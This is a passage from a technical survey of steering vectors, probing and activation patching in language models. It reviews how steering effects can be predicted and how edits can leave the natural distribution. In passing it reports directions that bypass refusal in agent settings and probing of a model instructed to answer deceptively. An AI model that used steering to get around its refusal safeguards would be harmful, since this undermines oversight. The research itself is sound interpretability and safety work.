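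$$\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i o_i^2\,\|w_i-\mu\|^2}},\qquad \mu=\sum_i o_i w_i .$$

The denominator is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the probabilities. Because the softmax isn't linear, this is again an approximation.

One of the two bounds can be large when the other is zero. Suppose 100 tokens are equally likely and their unembedding vectors all lie at distance 1 from μ. The denominator is then 0.1, which gives a large bound of 10ε, but the margin is zero, so an arbitrarily small perturbation can change the top token. In 360 high-confidence cases, Liu and colleagues found that their bound rose with the margin between the top two tokens (r = 0.62). Across 309 more varied prompts, the correlation with the margin was negative (r = −0.40), and the bound rose with the number of plausible tokens instead (r = 0.95). The bound is therefore a poor substitute for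 the flip distance when many tokens are plausible.

### Why an exact linear map for one input doesn't predict its response

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) reconstructs a language model's output for a given text using only linear maps, one for each input token. The relative error is below 10⁻¹³ in models with up to 14 billion parameters. However, these maps don't predict what happens when the input changes.

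The method writes each operation in the network as A(x)x, where the matrix A depends on the input. A contains the attention weights for attention, and the value of the gate for a gated neuron. Golden runs the network on an input x*, fixes every A at its value there, and multiplies these matrices to get the "detached Jacobian". The detached Jacobian times x* equals the network's output exactly. But fixing A drops the term in the true derivative of A(x)x that comes from A changing with x.

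The Swish function, x·sigmoid(x), illustrates the difference. At x = −2, its value is −0.238 and the sigmoid is 0.119, so the fixed map is 0.119x. This map is exact at −2, but at −1 it predicts an increase to −0.119, while the function falls to −0.269. The ordinary derivative at −2 is −0.091, which gives the right direction and predicts −0.329 at −1.

An exact fit at one point is a weak requirement. For any nonzero input x* and output y*, the matrix y*x*ᵀ/‖x*‖² also maps x* to y*, whatever network produced them. Golden's map contains much more information, since it comes from the network's own weights and shows how each input token contributed to the output. But a threshold depends on when gates open and attention shifts, and the map holds the gates and attention fixed. Golden notes that the map is accurate only at the input where it was computed, and that the map for a nearby input can be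 extremely different. The ordinary Jacobian is the right tool for small perturbations, even though multiplying it by the input doesn't reproduce the output.

### When to trust the calculation

The gradient is most reliable for small steps. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) approximated each layer of GPT-2 models by a 32-dimensional linear map. They used these maps to predict how much a step of size 0.1 along a concept's direction at each layer would change the final score for that concept. In GPT-2 Large, the predicted and measured effects ranked the layers almost identically on every task (rank correlation 0.99 or 1.00). In the smallest GPT-2, the average correlation was about 0.77.

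The same maps also worked well for spreading a larger intervention over several layers. An equal push at every layer often needed two to five times as much energy to reach the same target. But the linear calculation gave only the proportions of the push across layers. Nettasinghe and Joseph found its overall size, and therefore the threshold, by repeatedly running the full model.

Gradients predict the response better at late layers because less computation remains to make it nonlinear. On ReClor, Hu and colleagues replaced the last token's state at layer 54 of the original run with the state from the rewritten prompt. This changed the margin by 0.90 on average, and the gradient's prediction was off by 0.18. Averaging the gradient along the path reduced the error to 0.13. When they added a gradient estimate from either end of the two-layer window to the compact model, its AUROC rose from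 0.974 to at least 0.999, though there were only 14 failures to rank.

Even there, the gradient predicted the effect of the patch well but not the effect of rewriting the whole prompt. Rewriting the prompt changed the margin by 1.15 on average, and the effect of the patch differed from this by 0.39, more than twice the gradient's error in predicting the patch. Most of the remaining error therefore came from effects of the rewrite that the patch did not capture.

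If the response is smooth, one measured effect can also set the scale of a first-order prediction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) does this for 14 related steering directions in each of six combinations of model and concept. The method measures the steering effect of one reference direction, then estimates the effect of each other direction from its cosine with the reference and the strength at which it reaches a fixed side effect. The predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 to 1.00, but the predicted values for Gemma were too low throughout.

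An experimenter who has no measured effect can check for a plateau by computing the gradient again after a modest step. In the plateau example, the slope changes from −0.13 at the start to −0.42 after a step of 2. The slope has roughly tripled long before the predicted flip at 21, which is enough to reject the prediction. This check requires one perturbed run.

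## Predicting steering effects from probes and class separation

Predicting a steering effect from a gradient takes a backward pass for every input, and the prediction can be far off on a plateau. Someone who wants to steer a model would prefer a measurement that takes little compute, is made once on the direction or its training examples, and shows whether the direction will work, at which layer and at what strength.

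Steering replaces the hidden state h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where v is usually a contrastive direction and α is the strength. The experimenter repeats this for each token the model generates, so each addition affects later tokens partly by changing the text that precedes them.

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered replies from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. They counted a reply as a success if it answered the prompt coherently and showed the concept. Across all steering strengths α, contrastive directions succeeded in only 16 to 22% of attempts. As α increased, replies first lacked the concept, then succeeded, then became incoherent. The range of α that worked varied greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. In two of the models, steering along a probe's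 weights required an α about 20 times as large as steering along contrastive directions, so α means little by itself.

### Readable information that doesn't change the output

A direction may not steer well even if a probe can read the concept accurately. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and measures how the model's behaviour changes. They found that probe accuracy need not correlate with a property's importance for the task, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

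*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* compares probe accuracy with the effects of patching, layer by layer, in a vision transformer, which treats pieces of an image as tokens. An extra token, CLS, gathers information for the final classification. The 12-layer network learned to count up to ten squares and rectangles with 100% accuracy. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the count from an object's token with over 90% accuracy, but patching that token didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on object tokens, yet patching one from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The probe could read the count from the CLS token from the middle layers onwards, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

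Part of this mismatch follows from the architecture, since information can't move from an object's token to CLS after the last attention block. Patching CLS in the middle layers may fail because later attention blocks overwrite it. The middle-layer result for object tokens is more interesting, but the probe had to distinguish ten counts, while the patch only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. Even when the source image had three objects, patching one object's token into a one-object image never raised the answer above 2. The middle layers may therefore use a count too rough for a ten-way probe to decode accurately.

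Tiwari and colleagues studied a direction that does affect the output. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" deceptively about factual statements. A probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, and removing its direction flipped 18.1% of the answers. To find which parts of the direction were responsible, they ranked the 16,384 latents of an SAE in two ways. The first ranking used $|w\cdot d_i|$, the alignment between the probe's weights $w$ and the latent's direction $d_i$. The second used the average size of the gradient of the "True" minus "False" logit difference with respect to the latent's activation. The top 100 latents in each ranking had only 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

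Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for probe alignment flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. With 54 shared latents, the share rose to 27%. The gap was smaller on statements that had played no part in the ranking, at 12.2% for shared latents and 8.5% for probe-only ones. A further comparison used five random seeds:

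| 16 latents removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading, including activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

To first order, removing a latent changes the logit difference by $-f_i$ times the gradient with respect to $f_i$, the latent's activation. The alignment ranking leaves out both factors, and the gradient ranking leaves out $f_i$. Removing a latent that is inactive on a statement has no effect there, however high the latent ranks. Once Tiwari and colleagues took activation into account, removing 16 latents chosen from the probe alone had almost the same effect as removing the whole direction. Their result counts against judging latents by probe weights alone, but it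 comes from one layer of one model. No answer flipped in two of the twelve categories of statements, probably because the margins there were too large.

Steering may fail even when many directions are tried. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tried to correct a language model's errors on medical questions, which were weakly but reliably detectable from its hidden states. It tested fixed steering with contrastive directions, probe weights, several layers at once and subspaces of up to five dimensions, typically changing the hidden state by about 17% of its length. None of these methods corrected the errors.

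### Agreement and separation in the training examples

Better predictors use the examples that define the direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested two such predictors on Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, Braun computed a contrastive direction at layer 13 from 250 pairs of answers and evaluated it on 500 other questions.

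The first predictor is *directional agreement*, the mean cosine between each pair's difference and the resulting vector v. The second is the separation of the two classes along v. If μ is the midpoint between the class means, a state a has the coordinate

$$\kappa_a = \frac{2\,(a-\mu)\cdot v}{\|v\|^2},$$

which puts the mean of the negative examples at −1 and that of the positive ones at +1. The discriminability index d′ divides the distance between these means by the typical spread σ within a class, so that

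$$d' = \frac{2}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma^2=\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{var}(\kappa^+)+\mathrm{var}(\kappa^-)\big).$$

If σ is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the classes barely overlap. If σ is 2, d′ is 1, and with bell-shaped distributions about 31% of the examples fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. A trained probe might still separate the same classes well along another direction, so high probe accuracy doesn't imply a high d′.

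Braun measured a dataset's steerability as the slope of the mean logit difference between the two answers as α went from −1.5 to 1.5. Both predictors had statistically significant rank correlations with this slope. Datasets with better agreement and separation also had fewer questions on which steering moved the logit difference the wrong way.

The correlation with the slope may partly reflect step size. If all the pair differences have length r, then v has length r times their mean cosine with v, so poor agreement makes v shorter and the same α gives a smaller step. Braun also found that the individual pair differences were longer in the more steerable datasets. Step size doesn't explain the backfiring as easily, because changing the length of a small step shouldn't change the sign of its effect. Agreement therefore seems to measure something about the direction as well.

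Even when one direction steers a behaviour well, others can too. Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, and they worked about equally well despite pointing in different directions.

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used d′ to choose which layer to steer. They tested five behaviours in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 steered runs per behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, steering only at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ raised the median to 97% and took 15 runs, because they still had to test all five strengths at each layer. For free-form replies, the three-layer method achieved medians of 90 to 100%, depending on which tokens supplied the training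 states. The layer with the highest d′ was sometimes a poor choice. For sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, steering there lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.82, while steering at the best layer raised it to 0.88.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found no correlation between steering success and the gap between positive and negative examples (r = −0.045). They describe this gap as a difference in activations in one place and a difference in trait scores in another. Neither version divides by the spread within each class, so the result doesn't contradict Braun's, but it suggests that the distance between class means alone is not enough to predict steering success.

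### The Linear Accessibility Profile

The measures so far ignore the layers after the intervention. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, adds some information about them with the Linear Accessibility Profile (LAP), which consists of three numbers for each layer:

- $A_{\rm lin}$ is the fraction of prompts for which the correct next word comes first when we apply the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix directly to the layer's hidden state. This shortcut past the remaining layers is called the logit lens.
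- The *probe gap* is how much this fraction rises when a small trained MLP first adjusts the state. A large gap means that the layer contains the answer in a form that doesn't yet match the output.
- λ is the sensitivity to random noise. If f is the map from the layer to the logits and $\epsilon_k$ are ten random unit vectors,

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{\|f(h+s\,\epsilon_k)-f(h)\|}{s},\qquad s = 0.01\,\|h\|.$$

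To compare concepts, Billa built families of prompts with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", using similar numbers and templates in each. Billa then added the contrastive direction and measured the rise in the target word's probability. In five models, the highest $A_{\rm lin}$ at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across 24 families. In a more mixed set of tasks, the correlation across concepts was only 0.18 and not significant.

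Many families have an $A_{\rm lin}$ near zero and almost no steering effect, which inflates the correlation. Among families with $A_{\rm lin}$ above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three models but only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B. In those two models, the measure mainly separates concepts that steer from those that don't.

$A_{\rm lin}$ also helps to choose a layer. In four of five task families in Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer with the highest $A_{\rm lin}$ gave at least 99.7% of the best layer's effect. In the fifth, geography, that was the last layer, which gave only 0.1% of the best effect. When Billa excluded the last layer, the highest value was at the best layer. Trained probes were much less useful. They exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, yet for sequences such as days of the week, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the target's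 probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer.

Billa's explanation is that the late layers are roughly linear, so adding d to the state adds the logits of d (its product with the unembedding matrix) to the output. If these logits favour the target word, steering works. They did not favour it in the even/odd family, where more than 13,000 words ranked above the target. Steering had almost no effect there, even though $A_{\rm lin}$ was 0.27.

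This account applies best near the output. In Billa's transformers, $A_{\rm lin}$ was zero for the first 70 to 80% of the layers, and steering at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B had no effect on factual prompts. But Ferreira da Silva's rotation at layer 7 of Qwen 3-1.7B turned most of the output into Mandarin. So a direction can affect the output through later computation before it resembles any output word. Billa also used the contrastive difference at its natural size for most comparisons, so a layer where steering had no effect might only need a larger perturbation.

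Across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, λ, which measures how much a layer amplifies random perturbations, surprisingly correlated *negatively* with the steering effect, from −0.73 to −0.99 in the five task families. A layer's sensitivity to random noise is therefore a poor substitute for its sensitivity to a concept. Billa suggests that a high λ marks an unstable state in which steering has unpredictable results. Depth may also explain part of the correlation. States grow longer from layer to layer, so a step of fixed length is a larger relative change in an early layer. This tends to raise λ in early layers, while steering in these tasks works only in late ones. Billa found a pooled partial correlation of 0.51 for $A_{\rm lin}$ after controlling for depth, but reports no such check for λ.

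### How the effect changes with strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the response to α in a simplified model. It gives each context its own vector, converts the vector to logits with one matrix, and has learned the next-token probabilities exactly. For each token z, let M(z) be the average of log p(z) over the positive contexts minus its average over the negative ones. Adding α times the contrastive direction then gives

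$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{\alpha M(y)}}.$$

As α increases, the log-probability of a token z changes at a rate equal to M(z) minus the current average of M. Steering shifts probability towards tokens with high M, so this average rises with α. A token's probability can therefore rise at first and then fall once the average exceeds the token's own M. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability.

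Suppose "joy" and "glad" belong to the target concept, with M values of 2 and 1, and "table" has an M of 0:

| α | "joy" | "glad" | "table" | Concept in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The probability of "glad" peaks near α = 2.25, while the concept's total follows an S-shaped curve. The model also gives an exact threshold. Token z overtakes token y at

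$$\alpha^* = \frac{\log\big(p(y)/p(z)\big)}{M(z)-M(y)}.$$

This is the first-order threshold, which is exact here because the logits are linear in α. "Joy" overtakes "table" at α = 2.25. On another prompt, where "joy" starts at a probability of 0.001 and "table" is still at 0.90, steering along the same direction makes "joy" overtake "table" only at α = 3.40, so the threshold depends on the prompt even when the logits are linear.

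For small α, cross-entropy on ordinary text (the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next) rises by approximately ½α² times the variance of M, averaged over contexts. Halving α therefore cuts the increase to about a quarter.

In a real transformer, normalisation removes most of the extra length, so as α grows, the logits approach those of v alone. The damage levels off because the output no longer depends on the prompt.

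Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts. Individual token probabilities rose and fell as predicted. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero steering strength and levelled off at larger strengths. The share of replies that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but sometimes departed from it when punctuation was the most likely token and the text became incoherent.

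In most of the 50 behaviours Bas and Novak tested, trait scores instead peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The results probably differ because the probability of concept words can rise along an S-shaped curve without the reply being readable. For example, a string of synonyms for "happy" may score poorly as an expression of joy. Fan and colleagues' success rate also rises and then falls, as it must if success requires coherence.

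### From chat to agents

Developers usually choose the steering strength α in single-turn chats, but many models now work as agents that call tools over several turns. If the steering effect in an agent were a fixed multiple of the effect in chat, one measurement would be enough to convert between them. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested this by sweeping α in both settings, using directions that make a model refuse requests or stop refusing them.

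The ratio of the two effects varied with α, ranging from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama-3.1-8B and falling from 3.9 to 0.6 in OLMo-2-7B. In all five cases that Pinto could score, steering looked weaker in the agent at some strengths and stronger at others. Shifting the curve sideways fitted better than rescaling it vertically in all five, although in three of them the shift was not uniform along the curve. The table gives the strength that produces half of the full effect. Each model has its own scale for α, so only the ratios are comparable between rows.

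| Model and goal | Half-effect strength in chat | In the agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |

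Llama is the only model that clearly needed a stronger push as an agent, and its interval includes zero when Pinto leaves out the highest strengths. There is firmer evidence that some models needed a weaker push. Differences in the length of the hidden states don't explain this pattern. The states were 9 to 14% shorter in the agent setting in all five cases measured, which would be expected to lower the half-effect strength in every model, including Llama.

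Pinto also tried to predict the shift from Billa's measures. On four models, $A_{\rm lin}$ did far worse than guessing the average shift. λ explained 91% of the variance in models left out of the fit, but four models are too few to trust this result. Pinto's own predictor explained over 99% on the same four models, then predicted the wrong direction of shift for Gemma-3-12B. Billa designed the profile to predict success within one setting, so its failure here doesn't count against that use.

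### Forecasting a single attempt

Agreement, d′ and $A_{\rm lin}$ are averages over a set of examples, and their successful predictions are also about averages: which datasets respond most, which concepts respond at all, and which layers are worth trying. They don't include the margin of a particular prompt, which is needed to calculate the threshold in the simplified model, or any plateau around that prompt's hidden state.

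Hundia and colleagues also tested whether the geometry could predict individual outcomes. They used a coordinate, κ, to locate each steered test state on the line between the class means. On multiple-choice questions, this position predicted success for datasets with high d′ but not low d′. In free-form replies, the results were inconsistent across behaviours, models and ways of building the direction.

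Fan and colleagues had more success by observing the start of the steered reply. They generated its first few tokens, then ran the same tokens through the unsteered model and compared the hidden states at several layers. A classifier used these differences to predict whether the full reply would show too little of the concept, succeed or become incoherent. Its macro-F1 was about 0.80 for concepts it had trained on and 0.72 for new ones. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, averages over the three outcomes and has a maximum of 1. They used the classifier to find near-optimal strengths with a small fraction of the usual decoding compute. The search still requires generating a few steered tokens at each strength considered.

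## When an intervention moves the state off the natural distribution

The tests so far edit a hidden state and rely on the assumption that the network processes the result like a state from an ordinary input. But an edit can easily move the state outside the natural distribution, the set of states that ordinary inputs produce. The output may then change for reasons unrelated to how the network normally reaches its answer.

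### Why edits leave the natural distribution so easily

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) start with a simple case in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of the state (r, 0) with the second coordinate of the state (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2, or about 1.41, radii from the centre. This point is outside the disc even though each of its coordinates occurs in natural states. For pairs of states drawn uniformly at random from the disc, about 9% of such swaps land outside it.

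Swapping coordinate values between natural states always produces another natural state only if the set of natural states contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. For any such combination (t₁, …, t_d), each value t_i occurs in some natural state. We can start from the state with t₁ and copy in the other values one at a time. If every swap stays inside the set, the final combination is inside too. A convex set with this property must be a box with sides parallel to the axes or, for DAS, to the learned axes. Any correlation that rules out some combinations of values violates the condition.

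Steering has the same problem. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector to a model's states almost surely produces a state that no prompt produces. This result is weak by itself, because there are only countably many prompts, so almost any displacement will miss all of their states. A steered state could still be extremely close to a natural one.

Grant and colleagues measured how far three methods move a model's states from its natural ones. They tested mean-difference patching (adding the mean difference between contrasting states) and SAE reconstructions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and DAS in a published experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must be moved to match the points of another. For all three methods, the edited states were further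 from natural states than a second set of natural states was. This held even for mean-difference patching, which moves states along a single direction and changes behaviour reliably. They stress that the result doesn't make these methods invalid.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless if the later layers ignore it. Let ψ be everything the network computes after the edit. A displacement v makes no difference to the output if

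$$\psi(x+v)=\psi(x)\quad\text{for every natural state } x .$$

In the simplest case, the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W with Wv = 0, so moving the state along v doesn't change the product. Divergence is pernicious if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit.

Whether divergence from the natural distribution matters depends on the claim being tested. Suppose the later layers use only the sign of a coordinate b, and b tends to be large when another coordinate a is large. Copying a small positive b into a state with a large a creates an unnatural combination, but the output stays the same. This doesn't undermine a claim about which coordinates the network uses. It could undermine a claim about an intermediate layer, which might respond to the unnatural combination before a later layer discards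 the difference. Hidden pathways matter when the claim is that the network itself uses a direction, but may not matter when the claim is only that the direction can control the output.

Grant and colleagues give an example with four inputs and three gates:

$$u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5),$$
$$u_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-0.5),\qquad u_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).$$

The network answers A if the sum of the gates is positive and B otherwise. The mean difference between the two A states and the two B states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

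| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the mean difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the mean difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the mean difference flips both B states to A. From (0, 0, 1, 1), the flip comes from u₁, which natural A states also use. From (0, 0, 1, 0), it comes entirely from u₃, which no natural state activates. In a threshold sweep from (0, 0, 1, 0), the flip would occur at 0.67 times the mean difference, where u₃ opens. The gates that the network normally uses would open only at 1 and 2 times the mean difference.

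As a check, Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the edited state onto the nearest mixture of natural A states. This removes the flip caused by u₃, but it also removes the flip caused by u₁, because both edited states project to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is 0. The average of the two natural A states isn't an A state in this network, so the check can reject a real effect.

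A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, and a number v₄ that represents the context. After the edit that activates u₃, the network still answers A when v₄ is below 0.75, but answers C when v₄ is above it. Without the edit, the network answers C only when v₄ exceeds 1.25. They recommend that experimenters report how far their edits diverge from the natural distribution and repeat the edits in different contexts.

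### The dormant-pathway dispute

Training a direction can find such a pathway by accident. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with three hidden neurons. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal passes through h₃. h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

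Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same output we would get by patching h₃. Along this direction, the two inputs differ only in the disconnected neuron h₁, and the patch changes the output only through the dormant neuron h₂.

Distance from the natural states can't be used to identify the misleading direction. All natural states lie on the line (x, 0, x). Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 from this line, while patching the misleading direction gives (3, 2, 1), which is only 2.45 from it. The size of the edit doesn't help either, because a swap along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two states, as Tanyel and Ayvaz point out.

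Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They used DAS to search for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, both in the residual stream after layer 8 and in the hidden neurons of that layer's MLP. Earlier work had found this MLP unimportant for the task. It has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state have no effect on anything later. The table shows the share of the original logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

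| Patch | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, keeping only what the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a component of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, which Makelov and colleagues call an interpretability illusion. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP has learned. They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. They therefore recommend searching in the residual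 stream, where no other path can carry the same information around the patch.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that testing a direction by removing its disconnected part also rejects good directions. In the three-neuron network, the part of h₃'s direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so the test would also classify h₃, the neuron that carries the signal, as an illusion.

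This calculation depends on leaving the remaining part shorter than a unit vector. If we rescale it to length 1, patching along it changes the output to 5 and keeps the whole effect. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but here rescaling removes the illusion. The misleading direction also keeps its whole effect after rescaling, because only one direction in this network affects the output, so the example is too small to test the method. In GPT-2, the test did separate the two learned directions.

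Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they consider a failure to find anything. They also point out that the logit measure can be large when little has changed. If the right answer's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the patch has removed half of the logit difference. In the IOI task, however, the average difference is about 3.5, so removing 46.7% of it is a substantial change. Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may simply produce the source's answer.

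The two groups mostly agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues reran the IOI experiment and got accuracies of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They regard the MLP result as a fact about distributed representations and object to calling it an "illusion". Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is an author of both the reply and the published version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

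The MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the name order and normally cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out but consider it unlikely, since random weights give the same result. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison, replacing the whole MLP state doesn't push the answer towards the wrong name, which supports the view that the intact network doesn't produce this effect. But patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept also has a larger effect than patching the whole state, so a larger effect doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. Some later work has followed Makelov and colleagues' advice. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) patches only the residual stream and chooses subspaces that depend little on each other, instead of those with the largest effect.

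### Planting pathways to test the detectors

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful interventions used the wrong pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding pathways of their own to GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit reads the normalised input $\tilde x$ of a later MLP along a direction u:

$$a(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot\tilde x-b),\qquad b=\max_{\text{prompts}}(u\cdot\tilde x)+\delta .$$

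The cut-off b lies slightly above the highest value on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is inactive on all of them and the model behaves as before. Half of the 24 units in each configuration read directions in which natural states vary a lot, so an edit can activate them by moving the state too far along one of these directions. The other half read directions in which natural states barely vary.

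The pathways come in four types. *Silent* pathways are new units that write directly to the output. *Hijack* pathways drive one existing neuron beyond its natural range, and *distributed* pathways spread the same drive over 64 neurons. *In-range* pathways use 128 neurons and keep each within its natural range, so only their combination is unusual.

The two tasks were subject–verb agreement ("The keys near the cabinet" followed by "are" or "is") and gender ("The king from Paris said that" followed by "he" or "she"). Across 928 configurations, Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, including full patches, mean-difference steps and DAS swaps. They then switched the planted pathways off and checked whether the answer changed. If an intervention produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success.

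Distance from natural states was a poor way to recognise these cases. On the gender task, two measures of distance at the edited layer had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 among successful interventions, worse than chance in every model. Wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural states than genuine ones were, as in the three-neuron example. On agreement, the AUROC ranged from 0.20 to 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small edits change the decision, while genuine successes often need larger ones. When they included failed interventions and used distance to detect all interventions whose margin came mostly from a planted pathway, the AUROC was higher, at 0.53 to 0.84. Distance therefore gives some warning that an edit has activated something unusual, but it doesn't show whether a success is genuine.

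An edited state's closeness to natural states is weak evidence that the edit works through the network's usual mechanism. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its edited states in Gemma 3 had cosines above 0.99 with the originals and nearly normal lengths. Edits of similar size at a neighbouring position had much less effect, which is good evidence against general disruption but doesn't exclude a hidden pathway. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) labels a patch "pernicious" if the state is far from natural ones and the effect is at least 10% of the original difference. This rule would miss patches that succeed through the wrong mechanism while staying close to natural states, and it would flag genuine successes far from them.

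Edits that move the state equally far can also damage the output in different ways. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares suppressing one SAE latent strongly with suppressing several together. Both edits made the state about 1.5 times as long, with a cosine similarity of 0.64 to the original. Suppressing the single latent produced filler about strategy, while the joint edit produced placeholder text. Edits of matching strength along random directions produced placeholder text far less often.

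### Clamping the later neurons

Since distance at the edited layer is unreliable, Liu and Chen test what happens further on. Their test, called Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), has four steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final position, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Run the intervention and note which answer it produces.
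3. Run it again, but force each later neuron to stay within its range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the layers before it.
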